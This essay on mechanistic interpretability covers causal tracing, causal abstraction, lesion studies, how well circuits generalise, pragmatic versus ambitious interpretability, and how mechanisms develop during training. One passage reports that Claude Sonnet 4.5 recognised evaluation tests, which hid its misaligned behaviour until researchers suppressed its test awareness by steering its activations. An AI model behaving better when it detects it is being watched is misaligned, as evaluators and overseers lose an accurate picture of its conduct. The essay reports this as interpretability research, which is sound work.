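Causal tracing also assumes that the model's components are separate enough that it makes sense to replace one of them, and that the replacement state is meaningful input for the later layers. Lin and Liu complain that researchers rarely state such assumptions. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers gave the same result, but it is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles.

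These assumptions are substantive, and some are false in particular experiments, but they are not a theory of how the network works. Similarly, a mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding steadily as it warms and reaching the patient's temperature. Both assumptions are claims about physics, and its readings would be wrong if either were false, but they don't explain why the patient has a fever.

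We can apply this test to causal tracing by granting all its assumptions for GPT-2 XL and asking what they imply about factual recall. The assumptions are preconditions for interpreting the measurement, and they are compatible with any pattern of effects on the map, including small effects everywhere. So they don't imply that the model recalls facts in a particular place, let alone that there is an early site, that MLPs matter more than attention there, or that the last subject token is special.

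The assumption that the chosen components account for everything is a partial exception, since it is a claim about how the model works. But a researcher does not need it to measure how much restoring one state helps, only to conclude that the state, or a circuit built from such results, is the whole explanation.

The hypothesis of Meng and colleagues has a better claim to be a theory. Machamer and colleagues observe that biologists sometimes use "theory" for a hierarchy of mechanism schemata, which are general descriptions of a type of mechanism and need not hold universally. A complete account of factual recall could be a theory in that sense, even if it covered only some models and some facts. But it would need evidence from many kinds of experiment. Causal tracing helped Meng and colleagues think of their hypothesis and supports parts of it, but one can't derive the hypothesis from the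 traces.

Causal tracing is no closer to being a theory of interpretation. It relies on the idea that a claim about a component should be tested by intervening on it, but this idea comes from interventionism and is older than the method. The idea also leaves open what else a correct explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, while Williams and colleagues would judge an explanation by its usefulness for a given purpose. Both could accept the same trace of the Space Needle prompt and still disagree about whether an explanation based on it was correct.

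## Can causal intervention ground a broader theory of how networks work?

Causal tracing is one of the simplest experiments in a wider research programme aimed at understanding networks by changing their internal states. Even if causal tracing is not itself a theory, the programme might provide the basis for one. The boldest version of this idea is in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argue that interventions determine what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

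### What it means to carry out an algorithm

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that neuroscientists who could record and change any activity in a brain as precisely as they liked would still be far from understanding thought, because they would not know what the activity computes. People who study neural networks are already in this position, apart from limits on computing power.

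Geiger, Harding and Icard treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after its activations are redescribed with a reversible function. Interventions are then more than a way to get evidence, because the claim that a network first computes $x + y$ is partly a claim about what it would output if that sum were different.

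The account also goes some way towards explaining what a state represents. If a state has one value when two shapes match and another when they don't, and later steps rely on the difference, then the state represents whether the shapes match. (This takes for granted that the inputs and outputs already mean something.)

Errors are harder to account for. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes match but wrongly treats a square and a diamond as the same. An algorithm that counts a square and a diamond as a match describes the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents this pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well, and the definition of implementation gives no reason to do so.

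The definition also sets no limit on the reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without a limit, a network that solves a task implements practically every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence and keep the definition, but they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and an arbitrary function doesn't help us do that.

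A child may be able to tell whether two faces have the same expression. If the child represents sameness in general, they should also be able to tell whether two arrows both point up or both point down. We can make this kind of prediction about a network only if we find the encoding that the network itself uses. Otherwise, we can't expect a new input to produce the right state. There is some evidence that this works. In a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task.

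They don't say which encodings qualify in general, and they expect the answer to differ between systems and tasks. To find out, researchers will need to know how the system learns. So interventions can define implementation but can't by themselves identify which implementations are worth knowing about.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by observing what happens when part of it is missing. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried this and other neuroscience methods on the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, disabled each one in turn, and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

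Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the processor has a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). Transistors make up logic gates, which make up the adder. The lesion experiments correctly identified causes, but Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would hold for other games. They regard localisation as only the first step towards understanding.

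Researchers can intervene on networks more exactly and repeatably than on brains, but this was also true of the simulated processor. The processor was deterministic, and researchers could manipulate every wire, so imprecise experiments can't explain the failure.

The kind of intervention matters more. Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation. An interchange intervention might have revealed even more. Suppose one register holds 3, another holds 4, and the processor outputs 7. Copying the first register's eight bits from a run in which it held 5 changes the output to 9, as we would expect if the processor adds the two numbers. Copying only the bit that stands for 4 turns the 3 into 7 and the output into 11, which matches neither run. The experiment works for someone who already suspects that the eight bits belong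 together, but that is hard to tell from a list of 3,510 lesions.

Language models can have something like Donkey Kong transistors. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, the reduction was 24 per cent. This is a strong result by the usual standards, but giving the neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The answers depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

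### Which parts should a theory mention?

Interventions leave open which units a theory should be about. Mueller and colleagues suggest four criteria for choosing them:

- sparsity, or using as little of the network as possible;
- generality, or covering as many inputs as possible;
- selectivity, or explaining the behaviour in question and little else;
- faithfulness, or staying true to the original model.

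Researchers often measure faithfulness, and increasingly sparsity, but rarely the other two.

The criteria can conflict. Adding components to a circuit usually makes it more faithful but less sparse. Mueller and colleagues look for units that no alternative can beat on one criterion without losing on another, but several kinds of unit could pass that test. The best choice also depends on the purpose. People need to understand the units in an explanation, but this matters less for editing a model.

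Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that physics can treat temperature as a basic quantity or as a measure of how particles move. A theory of networks might similarly justify its units by showing how they arise from something more basic. Sparse autoencoders don't yet justify their features this way, since autoencoders with different random starting values can learn different features from the same model.

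### Does a mechanism hold elsewhere?

Generality is probably the most important criterion for a theory. Recent evidence suggests that descriptions of a mechanism's function generalise better than lists of its parts.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied their values from a simpler question that asked only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. The same neurons worked for rewordings of the question, but much less well for other questions. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common could produce this change. Yavuz therefore found neurons that mattered for a particular question, but not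 a general mechanism for two-step reasoning.

Whole circuits can also fail to carry over from one variant of a task to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

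Smaller changes may make no difference. Makou and colleagues varied how common the tokens were in a copying task and swapped activations between prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, swaps at the best layer gave the predicted answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, and the rate hardly depended on whether the tokens in the two prompts were equally common.

The pattern is similar across models and training. Biderman and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues found high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across training and model sizes, even when the components that carried them out changed. According to *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), circuits such as induction heads recur in many models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can preserve what a circuit does while changing which heads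 do it.

The finding that head 9 of layer 9 copies the name is true of only one model. Many models might share the more general algorithm, in which late heads copy whichever name earlier heads have not ruled out. This is a reason to prefer causal abstraction to a map of important components, because causal abstraction tests algorithms that are described without reference to particular heads.

There is much less evidence about frontier models. A well-known intervention on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked without a detailed account of the mechanism.

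### Aiming for usefulness instead

When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising the tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations and repeated the tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

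*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 statement from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used this as its leading example. The team had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal and would instead judge its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for the Sonnet problem, while subtracting a simple vector had worked.

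The team had drawn a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 studying them, but couldn't tell whether better reconstructions of a model's activations counted as progress. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes based on autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

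The pragmatic view is compatible with a search for understanding, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from a hypothesis about a network. But the team is wary of evidence from very small models such as GPT-2 small, because it might reveal only quirks of those models. This is a reasonable worry about the IOI circuit, which was found in GPT-2 small.

Joshi and colleagues want practical tests to rule out rival explanations. They think the autoencoder probes failed because the training data did not determine which features would generalise. They recommend using the theory of transportability, which studies when a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Ideally, researchers could use it to predict which prompts an edit will work for before making the edit.

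The two sides are closer than they may seem. The DeepMind team also tells researchers to test on different data and to look for ways a proxy could mislead them. Joshi and colleagues say that predicting where an edit will work is an open question, so their theory can't yet replace such tests.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working than people who found it by trial and error. Gao also points to progress with models trained to have very few connections. In these models, behaviours about as complex as the IOI task need only about six neurons and attention channels, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each.

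However, researchers trained the sparse models from scratch, so the result doesn't show that existing models can be explained this simply. Gao concedes that every current method scores zero on the field's strictest tests. One commenter objects that nobody could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that omitting any of them might invalidate the explanation.

### How the mechanism got there

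Biderman and colleagues consider most mechanistic interpretability descriptive, because it studies finished models rather than why training produced their mechanisms. They want a science of AI that lets researchers predict what training will produce, correct it when it goes wrong, and eventually design it to produce the properties people want.

Patching a finished model could find induction heads and the previous token heads they depend on, but finding out when and in what order they formed requires studying training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 transformers. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed at the same time. Previous token heads had developed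 first. An induction head depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which explains why one-layer models don't go through this change.

Something similar may happen with facts. In other work that Kendiukhov reviews, models learning new facts quickly formed a rough circuit, which then became more efficient, and deeper layers developed before shallower ones. A causal trace of a recently learned fact could therefore differ from a trace of one learned earlier.

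Training data also shape a model in detail. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that Pythia-14M, a very small language model, responds in specialised ways to hundreds of identifiable patterns in its training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses this dependence to influence what a network learns. By changing the training data, the researchers could select which of two algorithms a network would use to check whether parentheses balance.

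They chose the data with the help of the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory. This theory describes a trained network by how far its parameters could change without making its predictions worse. If $\epsilon$ is a small permitted increase in the loss (a measure of the network's error), the volume of nearby parameter settings that stay within the limit is roughly

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

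where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a network with only two parameters, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to them. If the loss rises by $u^2 + v^2$, the permitted changes fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If it rises by $(u + v)^2$, any two changes that cancel out are harmless. The permitted changes then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower coefficient means that the data leave the parameters more freedom.

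This geometry is directly linked to patching, because changing a component's parameters gives exactly the same predictions as patching its new output into the original network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, therefore expected the components that matter most under intervention to have the least freedom in their parameters. They tested this on 154 training snapshots of Pythia-1B, using a task in which the model has to close nested brackets. They first identified a circuit by intervention and then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLPs.

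Between consecutive snapshots, changes in a component's causal effect tended to accompany changes in its curvature, which measures how quickly small parameter changes alter the predictions (median rank correlation 0.51). But much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by components across the model, so a change in curvature is not a reliable sign that a particular component is taking on a role. The evidence also comes from one model and one skill, which the model had only partly learned.

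Even so, the two approaches have complementary weaknesses. Researchers can measure the geometry automatically for every component throughout training, but it doesn't show what a component computes. Interventions can help with that, but researchers have to design them for each task, and the results depend on the replacement values. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) predicts a similar division of labour, in which a "learning mechanics" becomes the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology.

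The theory of how networks work is far from complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that some theorems about very wide networks can explain why training succeeds but may not explain how networks learn features, which are what interpretability researchers most want to understand.

A better theory of training could address what Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open by predicting which encodings training tends to produce. Researchers could then rule out arbitrary encodings before testing an algorithm. Interventions would in turn give the theory specific facts to explain, such as the finding that early attention strongly affects factual recall in Qwen models but not in most Llama models.
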